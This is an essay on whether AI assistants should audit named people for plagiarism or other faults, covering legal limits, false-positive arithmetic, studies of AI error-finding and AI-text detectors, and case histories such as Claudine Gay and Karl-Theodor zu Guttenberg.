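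These rules also cover less than a plagiarism checker flags. Misconduct must be a significant departure from accepted practice, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest mistakes do not count. The rules normally exclude conduct more than six years old unless the researcher has continued to use it. Under a revision that universities had to adopt by January 2026, plagiarism does not include reusing one's own text or the limited use of near-identical phrases to describe a common method. Many of the passages that software flags in 80 old papers would therefore not count as misconduct.

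Confidentiality protects innocent scholars, but it also lets a university suppress a justified complaint, especially one about its own president. A donor could reasonably take such a complaint to the trustees first, and to a newspaper only if the trustees do nothing for several months. An assistant could suggest that order and draft the complaint.

### The French ban on profiling judges

French law reverses the public-role test for judges and court clerks. Since March 2019, it has prohibited anyone from using their identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Three years earlier, a lawyer named Michaël Benesty had launched Supra Legem, a website that showed how often particular administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. Some judges rejected nearly all of them, and others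 far fewer.

Few officials have more power over individuals than judges, and their rulings are public acts. Under the tests described above, audits of judges would be among the easiest to justify. France nonetheless protects judges from such audits. It also forbids comparing a judge with colleagues, which would make an audit of one judge fair.

The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to lawyers choosing courts by their likely verdicts. There are other arguments for the ban. French judges often decide in panels and deliberate in secret, so a judge's name on a ruling doesn't reveal how that judge voted. A judge may also look harsh only because they handle harder cases. These are good reasons to do the statistics carefully, but they seem much weaker as reasons to threaten a researcher with prison, particularly when a migrant's chance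 of staying in France may depend on which judge hears the appeal.

An assistant still has to obey the law where it operates. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to say what kind of information is missing and why when they leave something out for legal reasons. A French user who asked about a particular judge would then at least know that the law had limited the answer.

### Conditions on the report

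When a request passes the tests, an assistant can still decide what form its findings take. Supporters of this position might ask it to do the following:

- Quote each suspicious passage next to its source, with page numbers or links, so that anyone can check it.
- Grade the findings, so that a missing quotation mark does not count the same as a copied page.
- Give the most plausible innocent explanation for each finding, and remove those where it is clearly correct.
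- Check comparable people by the same method, or say that nobody has.
- Leave out the target's home, family and anything else that does not bear on the fault.

Suppose the assistant first flags 40 passages in the president's papers. It then checks the earlier sources and finds that 18 are stock phrases, nine are quotations whose quotation marks the software missed, and five come from the president's own earlier work. The other eight are two whole paragraphs with no citation and six sentences that cite their source but lack quotation marks. This result may interest the donor less than a claim of "40 cases of plagiarism", but the president would find it harder to dismiss.

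Some companies already encourage parts of this. In a 2025 text, OpenAI asked models to support personal data with citations when possible. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This could help when a donor asks for "the papers where the president cheated", which assumes that such papers exist. For home and family details, an auditor could use Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. It finds and masks personal information in text. The auditor would have to adjust it to keep authors' names, and it might miss a remark about a sister's school that identifies the family.

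The comparison is the most demanding condition, since reading the work of 20 other presidents could take 20 times as long as the original audit. Reading a random sample of their papers would be faster. If even that is too much, the requester can simply state that nobody has checked any comparable scholar.

### The donor's request and four variants

The table shows how the tests and conditions might apply to the donor's request and to four versions of it.

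| Request | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| The donor wants the president's 80 papers checked for plagiarism | Checks them and attaches all five conditions |
| The donor wants the same check on a student's essays | Declines and explains how to complain to the college |
| The donor wants embarrassing posts that the president wrote at 17 | Declines, unless the donor has a specific serious allegation |
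| A former partner wants the papers checked and the president's new address | Refuses to find the address, and probably declines the rest |
| A government office wants faults in the work of professors who criticised it | Refuses |

A classmate who believes the student copied their work can upload both essays and ask for a comparison. This tests one allegation without searching through everything the student has written, so the assistant can be fair to the classmate without auditing the student.

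The former partner's request is harder, because the papers are just as public as they were when the donor asked. But the former partner also wants the president's address, and that should change how the assistant sees the plagiarism check. Someone trying to find a former partner may also want something to threaten them with, and if the assistant misjudges the motive, the president could get hurt. If the former partner had asked only about plagiarism, the assistant would have had no reason to treat the request differently from the donor's.

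A government can have legitimate reasons to check research. If an agency that funds 3,000 scientists asks an assistant to screen a random sample of their papers, the assistant should help. The office in the table is different because it chose its targets for their criticism. But a careful official would submit the names without saying how the office chose them, and the assistant might then see nothing wrong.

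### Whether the conditions are paternalistic

Some users will resent these conditions. The donor asked for a list of copied passages, and an assistant that adds innocent explanations and a sample of other presidents may seem to be correcting the donor's morals. OpenAI shares part of this worry. In a passage from its new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

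Most of these conditions aren't paternalistic in the strict sense of restricting people for their own good, because they protect the target. Similarly, a locksmith who asks whether a customer lives in the house is protecting the people who live there. Some conditions also help the requester. Șercan thought one mistake would ruin everything, so she would probably have wanted to know which passages had an innocent explanation.

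The charge has more force for people who, unlike the donor, can't afford a firm that attaches no conditions. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not want AI's benefits concentrated in a few hands. Insisting on a comparison group that takes a lot of work would undermine that aim. It seems better to require only the conditions that are easy to meet, such as quoting sources and leaving out the address, and to offer the comparison as an option. The assistant should also avoid lecturing. It is useful to state that 32 of 40 flags were false, but probably not to add a paragraph on the ethics of accusation.

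### Whether requesters would ignore them

The conditions will be least effective against people who intend to misuse the help. The donor can still delete the explanations and send a newspaper the two worst paragraphs. A determined requester can also avoid the tests from the start by inventing a good reason or splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces, and models do not always follow their own rules.

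The conditions do not all fail in the same way, though. If the assistant never looks up the president's address, the donor can't publish it from the file. Requesters can delete an explanation, but they have to do so deliberately, and many of them are not set on harming the person named. A student reporter who receives eight graded findings will probably print something close to them, but might turn 40 unexplained flags into 40 accusations.

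Deleting the explanations could also be risky for the donor. Under the Sullivan rule, a president who counts as a public figure can win a libel case by proving that the accuser knew a statement was false. A donor who announces 40 cases of plagiarism after reading that 32 were innocent has made this knowledge much easier to prove, and the president's lawyers could ask for the chat log.

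## How often AI findings about one person are wrong

The case for helping the donor assumes that an audit mostly finds real faults. If most of the findings are false, refusal looks better, and equal checking and help under conditions both take much more work because somebody has to throw those findings out.

### Why rare faults lead to false findings

Suppose the president's 80 papers contain 4,000 passages, four of them plagiarised. Suppose also that the assistant catches 75% of plagiarised passages and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound ones. It will find three of the four and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 3,996. The donor gets a list of about 23 passages, only three of which are plagiarised, a precision of about 13%.

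The calculation is a simpler version of the earlier one for matching anonymous accounts:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the share of passages that the president plagiarised, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate. Here b is only 0.1%, so sound passages outnumber plagiarised ones by about 1,000 to 1, and even a tiny error rate on the sound ones swamps the real findings. If the president had plagiarised 40 passages, the same assistant would find 30 of them and raise about the same 20 false alarms, for a precision of 60%. Precision therefore depends on the target as well as the software, and it is worst for people with clean records. If the president had copied nothing, every flag would be false.

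Real software has the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested programs that look for invented citations, which AI writing tools sometimes produce. If 2% of citations are invented, more than 19 out of 20 flags from some of these programs would be false alarms. The share was lower for better models. In a May 2026 run, two Claude models wrongly flagged about 7% and 13% of real citations. If 2% of citations were invented and the models caught about 90% of them, as they did in a later run, roughly one in five of the first model's flags would be right, and one in eight of the second's.

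### Publishing only the worst result

Suppose the donor audits 100 presidents who have never plagiarised anything, and publishes only the worst result. Each president gets 20 false alarms on average, but some get more by chance. If the false alarms are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the highest of the 100 counts will usually be a little over 30. The donor can then truthfully announce that software found more than 30 suspicious passages in one president's work, against an average of 20, even though that president plagiarised nothing.

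False alarms in real papers are probably not independent. A chemist who describes the same procedure in every paper may set off the software every time. The unluckiest president in a real group would then stand out even more.

If 100 donors each audit one president, and only those with an alarming list call a newspaper, its readers will see the same results as if someone had chosen the worst ones on purpose. Each donor who calls may sincerely believe that the list means something, having run only one audit.

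A reporter who receives such a list could ask how many people the donor checked, but the donor may not know about the other 99 audits. Running the same check on something the donor did not use, such as the president's dissertation, would be more useful. If the president was merely unlucky, the rate of flags there should be close to the average.

### What a comparison group shows

In the first example, the president had 23 flags. If blameless presidents average 20 flags in the same kind of audit, more than a quarter of them would get 23 or more by chance, so the count is almost no evidence that this president copied anything. Sixty flags would be much stronger evidence.

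Three of the 23 passages are plagiarised, so the comparison doesn't clear the president either. Someone has to read all 23 to find those three.

For comparison, the AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of a random sample of machine learning papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. A researcher with 80 such papers could expect about 370 flags, so a headline about hundreds of suspected errors in one professor's work could be true of nearly any prolific researcher in the field. Citations are often wrong too. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies that found a quotation error rate of 14.5%. In most of these errors, the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it.

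### Tip-offs and dislike

Sometimes a requester has good reason to suspect a fault before the audit begins. Suppose one president in 50 has plagiarised seriously, and a former colleague reports that chapter three of one president's dissertation copies an obscure thesis from 1994. If people are 20 times as likely to make such a specific report about a plagiarist as about an innocent president, the odds that this president is a plagiarist rise from 1:49 to 20:49, which raises the probability from 2% to about 29%.

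The donor's anger over an admissions decision doesn't change the probability that the president plagiarised, which stays at 2%, because presidents who plagiarise are presumably no more likely than others to turn down the donor's candidate. The donor's dislike would be evidence only if it came from something connected with plagiarism, such as having caught the president copying before.

A specific tip also shortens the search. If chapter three has 50 passages and the president copied four of them, the assistant will find three and raise about 0.2 false alarms, so over 90% of its flags will be right. For the donor who searches all 4,000 passages with the same assistant, the figure is 13%. Vague tips help much less. A rival who says the president is "known to cut corners" doesn't identify any passages to check, and might say the same about an honest scholar.

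A requester can also have a good reason to suspect a whole group, as Emilia Șercan did with busy Romanian officials. If half of a group's theses are plagiarised, a checker that catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the honest ones will be right in 79% of its accusations. Most of its accusations would be wrong in a group whose members seldom plagiarise.

### Tests of AI error-finding

Early tests went badly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged the errors, which were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known one. Each model ran eight times and rarely found the same errors again. The models also missed different kinds of errors.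 Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the mathematical errors but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images.

Newer systems have done much better on part of this collection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reports that Google's tool found 26 of 29 errors (89.7%) in equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science papers. o3 had already done best on this type of error. The 89.7% figure measures only recall, so it does not show how many correct equations the tool would flag.

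The most encouraging precision figure comes from *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), which found that 83.2% of the AI's flags were real mistakes. One call to GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second tried to remove false findings. The researchers judged the remaining 316 flags themselves. These came from 60 papers in which the system had already reported a potentially serious mistake, so precision may be lower elsewhere. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human reviewers rated 86 as substantive, or about 27% of all the flags. The system also caught only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers.

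Finding errors in mathematical proofs is still hard for AI systems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested them on papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. After eight attempts, the systems missed about 40% of the known errors. They also flagged several possible errors per paper that matched no correction.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) measured how often AI auditors flag correct work. A small Claude model wrote short Python programs, and Dong kept those that passed the tests the model could see. A program counted as faulty if it failed a hidden set of tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models audited the programs several times without seeing the hidden tests, and a program counted as flagged if any audit reported a fault serious enough to block it. Dong also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audit scientific code in a similar way.

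| Audit | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code, GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| General code, three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, described as a whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, described as one step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of these studies, found slightly more faults than GPT-5.6 Terra and raised fewer false alarms, though the comparison was not strict enough to establish both improvements. If one program in 20 were faulty, about one in seven of Astra's flags would be right. That figure may understate its accuracy on other work, because the programs had already passed one set of tests and their remaining faults were hard to see. Two AI raters classified most of the faults that no auditor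 found as involving behaviour the instructions did not settle.

### Why the figures differ so much

Planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones, so a test that uses them can make software look more reliable than it is. Samsonau planted 68 fake citations and broken cross-references in papers, and the software found 67. Samsonau then asked a Claude model to judge the software's top findings on real papers, 379 in all. It rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Many of the false ones came from a crude title search that Samsonau has since replaced, so the current version should do better.

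Measured precision also depends on the answer key. Son and colleagues counted every flag that was not on their list as false, even though some might have been real errors that nobody had noticed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* calls its precision figures lower bounds for this reason. *To Err Is Human* had people judge each flag, so newly discovered errors could count as correct, but the results depend on who the judges were. This difference alone could account for a large part of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2%. The second study's newer model and the many minor mistakes it counted as correct could also contribute.

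Even careful answer keys contain mistakes. *HALLMARK* found that 27 papers it had labelled as invented were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of these and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged eight, so some flags that had looked correct were false alarms. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that were supposed to be clean. Eight of those flags looked like false alarms but pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, and the other four were wrong.

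An auditor can also find more faults by flagging more. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty general programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but each extra reading was another chance to flag a correct program. A product that a vendor says "finds 90% of errors" could do so by flagging almost everything. The donor would need to know how often the product flags sound papers in the president's field, and none of these studies measured that for plagiarism.

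### What happens when someone asks for faults

The donor's wording can affect the result. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same pieces of code with different instructions. Half of the 870 pieces in C and C++ had a security flaw. Every model flagged more code when asked for potential violations of the coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. The models flagged more of both the flawed and the sound code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 17 percentage points more of the flawed code and 23 points more of the sound code. Precision hardly changed, and models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw.

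Telling the models about an earlier accusation had a similar effect. Six of the eight flagged more code after reading that an automated analysis had marked it vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged sound code 32 percentage points more often after reading that the analysis had marked it vulnerable than after reading that it had marked it safe. A donor who pastes in a blog post calling the president a plagiarist may therefore get more findings, including more false ones.

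Asking for a particular number is riskier still. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with three to seven grammatical errors. When the prompt gave a number two higher than the true one, the four GPT and Claude models reported exactly that number in at least 93% of their answers. The two Gemini models hardly changed. In one case, GPT-4o found one valid error when asked whether the text had any. When told there were six, it repeated the valid one and invented five more, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. Saying only that the text had errors made much less difference. It added about half a reported error per passage for two models and had no clear effect on the others.

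Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover. In a small test, the auditor then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs, up from 10. It also seemed to flag more correct programs, but that increase could have been chance.

An assistant can avoid some of this, whatever the donor writes, by searching with its own neutral instructions that leave out the donor's accusation and any expected number of faults. This should reduce false findings, but the assistant may also miss some real ones, since a suspicious reader catches more of both.

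### Whether the author's identity matters

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) tested whether AI reviewers treat authors differently. Two models reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, in versions with no authors named, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from made-up institutions that sounded small. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers.

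The author's institution did not measurably affect the scores the models gave or the share of errors they found. One model's average score was 7.43 with no authors named, 7.44 for the prestigious universities and 7.38 for the obscure ones. Both models reviewed poorly whoever the author was, finding 12.1% of the planted errors, or 22.2% when an extra sentence told them to cross-check claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received.

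The result is reassuring, but both models were older ones that anyone can download (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large), and earlier studies of other AI reviewers did find a bias towards prestigious institutions. In the code experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, six of the eight models flagged more code when it was attributed to a newly hired junior developer than when it was attributed to a senior security engineer. GPT 5.2 flagged slightly less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no overall change. A developer's experience may seem more relevant to code quality than a university's name does to a calculation, which could explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

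The president would worry most about two influences that neither experiment tested. A model may have read years of news articles about a controversial president, and the donor's request may be openly hostile. Together, these could have a larger effect than the name of an unknown college.

### What plagiarism software measures

Plagiarism software measures matching text, so its results can mislead even when it works perfectly. In the earlier example, 32 of the 40 flagged passages had an innocent explanation, so a reader who took all 40 matches as plagiarism would be wrong about 32 of them.

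The overall percentage that such programs report is even harder to interpret. A paper could score 25% because of its reference list and a few long quotations, while another could score 2% because of one stolen paragraph. The order of publication also matters, because if the matching text appeared later, its author may have copied the president, or both may have copied a third person.

The software also misses plagiarism that leaves no matching words, such as a translated passage or an idea taken without credit. A language model can look for these and sort harmless matches from suspicious ones. But this exposes the president to the model's errors as well as the software's, and nobody can settle a dispute about a borrowed idea by comparing matching sentences.

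### Detecting AI-written text

Programs that look for AI-written text usually have no earlier source to compare it with, so they estimate from the writing itself whether a person or a model produced it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a test of four of these programs. The researchers collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four language models write matching versions. The table gives the results at the middle of the five cut-off scores they tried.

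| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

How often a flag is right depends heavily on the detector. If one newspaper column in 20 were AI-written, about 88% of GPTZero's flags would be right, compared with about 5% of RoBERTa's, which is no better than flagging columns at random.

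Pangram raised no false alarms in 1,992 human-written passages, but its true error rate on human writing could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false accusations for every million texts. About half of the passages came from old novels and the rest were news articles, blogs, reviews and CVs, so results might differ for speeches or academic papers. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through a tool that disguises AI writing. GPTZero then missed around half of them or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. A weaker detector may therefore be more likely to catch someone who openly uses AI to polish a text than someone who tries to hide it.

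The test's biggest gap is that every passage came entirely from a person or entirely from a model. In practice, a person may write a draft and ask a model to correct the grammar, or dictate notes and let it write the sentences. Jabarian and Imas point out that institutions may want to treat these uses differently, but that detectors cannot yet tell at which stage someone used AI.

### The accusation against Karsten Wildberger

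This gap mattered in June 2026, when the German weekly Die Zeit investigated Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs. Schach (2026), in *»Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung«*, reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several of the minister's speeches and guest articles. The evidence included results from Pangram. According to Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026), the program rated an April article in the business newspaper Handelsblatt as almost entirely AI-written. It rated a March article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (FAS) and large parts of several speeches in parliament as mostly AI-written.

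Kurier cautioned that Pangram cannot provide final proof, but a ministry spokesman then confirmed that Wildberger had used AI as a tool to help prepare the texts. The spokesman said responsibility always lay with the person, who had to "check, change and decide".

Pangram was right that AI had been involved, but it is still unclear how much of the work AI did. "With support" could mean that Wildberger supplied the arguments and a model wrote the sentences, or that the minister approved a finished text, and Pangram might give both the same score. The difference may not matter to readers who object to undisclosed AI writing, but it is the main question for anyone asking whether the minister did the thinking.

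The newspaper FAS took its article offline (Kammer, 2026, *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*). Handelsblatt also removed its article, but put it back after a review, adding a notice about the use of AI.

Wildberger was probably not unusual. Speechwriters for leading politicians said that AI had long been helping with the writing, according to *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik* (Markwardt, 2026). Days before the Wildberger report, a website had used AI-analysis tools on texts by Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, and Voigt had acknowledged using AI in his communications. *Warum Mario Voigt in der Kritik steht* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) describes the criticism that followed. Two politicians and some speechwriters are too few to establish a base rate. To find out whether Wildberger relied on AI more than other ministers, Die Zeit would have to run all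 of their speeches from the same months through the same program.

### People who share a name

An audit can describe real faults but attribute them to the wrong person. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft over a summary in its Bing search engine. Bing had combined an accurate description of his career with the real conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had received an 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy.

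Companies confused people with similar names long before language models. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after the credit bureau TransUnion flagged his name as matching one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In 2021, the US Supreme Court noted that TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses within seven months.

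Common names make mistaken identity very likely. Suppose 500 adults in a state share the president's name, and 3% of adults there have a criminal conviction. A search of court records will turn up about 15 people with that name and a conviction. Without other evidence linking one of them to the president, each has about a 1 in 500 chance of being the president. Scholars whose papers list only an initial and a common surname face the same problem, so an audit will probably make more false accusations against a Y. Zhang than against someone with a rare name.

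Checking the findings carefully does not always catch this. If the assistant adds a namesake's paper to the president's 80, and that paper contains a plagiarized page, a scholar who compares the two texts will correctly confirm the plagiarism, but also has to check who wrote the paper. AI tools are not especially good at this. In *HALLMARK*, the citation errors that models missed most often included real papers listed with the wrong authors. Samsonau warns that language models routinely mix up the details of different papers, producing references whose two identification numbers lead to different papers.

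To check that a paper is by a particular scholar, the assistant can compare the institution, field and usual co-authors, or use ORCID, which gives each researcher a unique number. If any of these conflict, it can leave the paper out. Private people are harder to tell apart. To make sure that an old drunk-driving arrest belongs to the librarian and not to a namesake, the assistant would need something like her date of birth or a former address, so it would have to collect more private information about her to avoid accusing her falsely.

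## What plagiarism campaigns found and what happened to the people named

If the donor published the audit, the president's university would have to decide whether the copied passages broke its rules, and the president might lose the job before the university decided. Academics and politicians in the United States, Germany and Austria have often faced public plagiarism accusations like this. Their accusers were often hostile, and many were at least partly right.

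### Claudine Gay

Claudine Gay, a political scientist, became president of Harvard in July 2023. That October a reporter from the New York Post asked the university about 25 passages in her articles that closely resembled other scholars' writing. An anonymous source had given them to the newspaper. Harvard's lawyers denied the allegations and threatened to sue. Two days later the university's governing board, the Harvard Corporation, voted to review her work.

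Three political scientists from other universities read the passages. They found no intent to break the rules but described nine as "of principal concern", according to Plagiarism Today's *Harvard Releases Details of Claudine Gay Investigation* (2024). Members of the Corporation then reviewed Gay's other publications, partly with software, and waived Harvard's usual bar on investigating work more than six years old.

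The public campaign began after a congressional hearing on December 5, where Gay and the presidents of MIT and the University of Pennsylvania would not say plainly that calling for the genocide of Jews broke their universities' rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that conservative activists then went through Gay's academic work. On December 10 one of them, Christopher Rufo, helped publish copied passages from her 1997 dissertation, which Harvard had not checked. The linguist Mark Liberman, commenting on Language Log's *The plagiarism circus*, could find no sign that Rufo, who was best known for fighting critical race theory, had cared about plagiarism before.

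On December 12, the Corporation announced that it had found "a few instances of inadequate citation" but no research misconduct (statement reproduced in Harvard Magazine, 2023). Gay corrected two articles. About a week later, Harvard said it had also found uncredited wording in her dissertation. Harvard's definition of research misconduct requires "intentional deception or recklessness", according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), and the review had found neither. Harvard holds students to a stricter standard, telling them that accidental copying is still plagiarism.

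Gay resigned on January 2, 2024, three weeks after the Corporation had cleared her of misconduct. She wrote that she had never claimed credit for other people's research. Experts consulted by CNN agreed that her work contained plagiarism but disagreed about whether and how Harvard should have punished her, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Harvard submits plagiarism investigation documents to Congress* (2024). D. Stephen Voss, one of the scholars whose wording she had reused, called the reuse technically plagiarism but did not think she had taken his ideas.

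It is hard to tell how much the plagiarism contributed to Gay's resignation. Liz Magill of the University of Pennsylvania resigned four days after the same hearing, though nobody had accused her of plagiarism, while Sally Kornbluth of MIT kept her job.

It is also unclear how her accusers found the passages. Jonathan Bailey, who runs Plagiarism Today, thought they had probably used iThenticate, an ordinary commercial program that looks for matching text. Nothing public shows that they used AI.

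### Neri Oxman and the plan to check MIT

The investor Bill Ackman had campaigned for Gay's removal. Two days after she resigned, Business Insider reported that Ackman's wife, the designer Neri Oxman, had copied parts of her 2010 dissertation. It published a second report the next day. ABC 17 News' *Bill Ackman calls out MIT, Business Insider* put the total at more than two dozen alleged instances in her dissertation and papers. Some of the text came from Wikipedia.

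Oxman had no part in running a university and had left MIT's faculty in 2020. Liberman thought the aim was clearly to retaliate against Ackman. A defender of the reports could say they tested whether Ackman would apply the same standard to his wife. Oxman apologised for missing quotation marks in the dissertation, and Ackman wrote that she "makes mistakes, owns them, and apologizes when appropriate", according to WHDH. Gay had also corrected her mistakes, but Ackman had been less forgiving of her. MIT does not seem to have published a verdict, and it is not clear what tools the reporters used.

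Ackman suspected that someone at MIT was behind the reports but did not share his evidence. He then announced his review of MIT's faculty, Kornbluth and the university's board, and promised to publish the results. He predicted that "no body of written work in academia can survive the power of AI" (Mollman, 2024, *Bill Ackman suggests AI-powered plagiarism checks will cause 'incredible embarrassment' in academia*). He imagined mass firings, donors withdrawing and professors suing each other, and wondered whether that might be a good thing. He also wrote that there are different kinds of plagiarism and that the right response "depends", roughly as Gay's defenders had argued.

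Ackman's plan was the best-known proposal for using AI to check professors for plagiarism, but he does not appear to have published any results, so it provides no evidence of what such a check would find.

### Ian Bogost's audit of his own dissertation

In December 2023, Ian Bogost, a professor who also writes for The Atlantic, ran his 68,038-word dissertation through iThenticate to see whether his own work would withstand the scrutiny Gay's had received. The magazine paid $300 for the check. The program flagged 74% of the text as similar to other sources, and Bogost spent several hours finding out why.

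| What Bogost had excluded so far | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| Copies of his own work, and later works discussing it | 26% |
| The bibliography | 23% |
| Text in quotation marks | 9% |
| A copyright notice on every page, and similar material | 3% |
| Everything that proved harmless when he read it | 0% |

Most of the first score came from a book Bogost had based on the dissertation. The program did not account for which text came first. The copyright notice matched a dozen or more other dissertations, including one about a bacterium in cats. With the score at 3%, there were still 87 possible cases of plagiarism, and Bogost had to click through many of them one by one. They included indented quotations, book titles and scraps such as "to preserve the".

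Bogost was judging his own work, and the program could not have found stolen ideas. His experiment also doesn't show that the charges against Gay were false. As Liberman pointed out, her accusers had put particular passages next to their sources, and so had Oxman's. The experiment is stronger evidence against Ackman's plan. MIT has roughly 1,000 professors, so at three hours each, checking their dissertations alone would take about 3,000 hours. Someone who published the raw scores without checking them could have accused Bogost of copying three quarters of his thesis.

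Bogost's result is also weak evidence against Ackman's prediction, because the plagiarism check found nothing in his dissertation. But he tested only the dissertation, and he had also written about 150 articles and papers and ten books.

### Later complaints in the United States

In the months after Gay resigned, anonymous complainants and conservative writers accused several more Harvard employees of plagiarism. They included the chief diversity officer, an official who handled sex discrimination complaints and a sociologist who studies Black families. All were Black women, like Gay. Other complaints concerned diversity staff at other universities and Robin DiAngelo, the white author of a bestseller about racism. The University of Washington dismissed the complaint against DiAngelo. The choice of targets suggests that the accusers were more interested in diversity programmes than in plagiarism,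 though this does not settle whether any particular passage was copied. It is not clear that the accusers used AI to find any of the passages.

The case of Darryll Pines, an engineer and the president of the University of Maryland, lasted longest. In September 2024 Luke Rosiak of The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, reported that a 2002 paper Pines had co-written contained about 1,500 words from a website published in 1996. The paper did not credit the website. Some of the same text also appeared in a 2006 paper by Pines and the same co-author.

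The university system hired a law firm, which arranged three rounds of outside review and examined other papers by Pines. In December 2025 the system announced that two papers contained another author's text, but that it had not found Pines responsible for including it. Plagiarism Today's *UMD President Darryll Pines Cleared of Plagiarism* considers this finding plausible but notes that outsiders can't check it, because the system did not publish the full report. The system also announced no correction to either paper. Pines kept the presidency after 15 months under suspicion, though many people who read the accusation will never hear about the outcome.

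An audit of Pines's papers could therefore have correctly identified copied text but blamed the wrong person. The same could happen to the president in the example if some of the 80 papers have co-authors, because an assistant that finds a copied paragraph usually cannot tell which author put it there.

### Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg

Germans take doctorates seriously, and many politicians have one. In February 2011 Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen, was writing a journal review of the published thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defence minister. He typed some phrases into Google and found them in other people's work. After a newspaper reported this, volunteers set up a website called GuttenPlag, where anyone could post a passage beside its source. They found copied text on about 94% of the pages.

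The volunteers used ordinary search engines and read a great deal. Many of them presumably disliked Guttenberg, a conservative who was then one of Germany's most popular politicians, but their motives hardly mattered because the evidence was plentiful and easy to check. The University of Bayreuth revoked the doctorate a week after the first report, and Guttenberg resigned as minister six days later. The university later concluded that he had deliberately deceived it.

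This case is probably the best argument for plagiarism hunting by outsiders. Bayreuth had given the thesis its highest grade, and no one there had noticed the plagiarism. The accusation was also unusually clear, so the university could act quickly.

### Stefan Weber's business

Stefan Weber, an Austrian communications scholar, has made a career of plagiarism accusations. He began after discovering in 2005 that a German theologian had copied his work. An investigation found that 86% of the first 100 pages of the theologian's dissertation came from Weber, and the theologian lost the doctorate.

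By 2021 Weber had five freelance helpers, charged up to $400 an hour and received about 50 enquiries a month, according to a New York Times profile reprinted by the NZ Herald. He used commercial software, including Turnitin, and relied on his very good memory. Most of his clients were men who wanted to discredit their former wives, or people in disputes with their neighbours over property lines. He also did some checking without a client, and complained to the staff of his children's after-school centre when he found that it had copied its teaching plan.

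Weber's political cases have had mixed results. Christine Aschbacher, Austria's labour minister, resigned within two days of his accusations in January 2021, before any university could have examined them properly. Johannes Hahn, whom Weber had accused years earlier when Hahn was science minister, kept his doctorate and became a European commissioner. Weber says that most of the people he has exposed have lost neither their titles nor their jobs.

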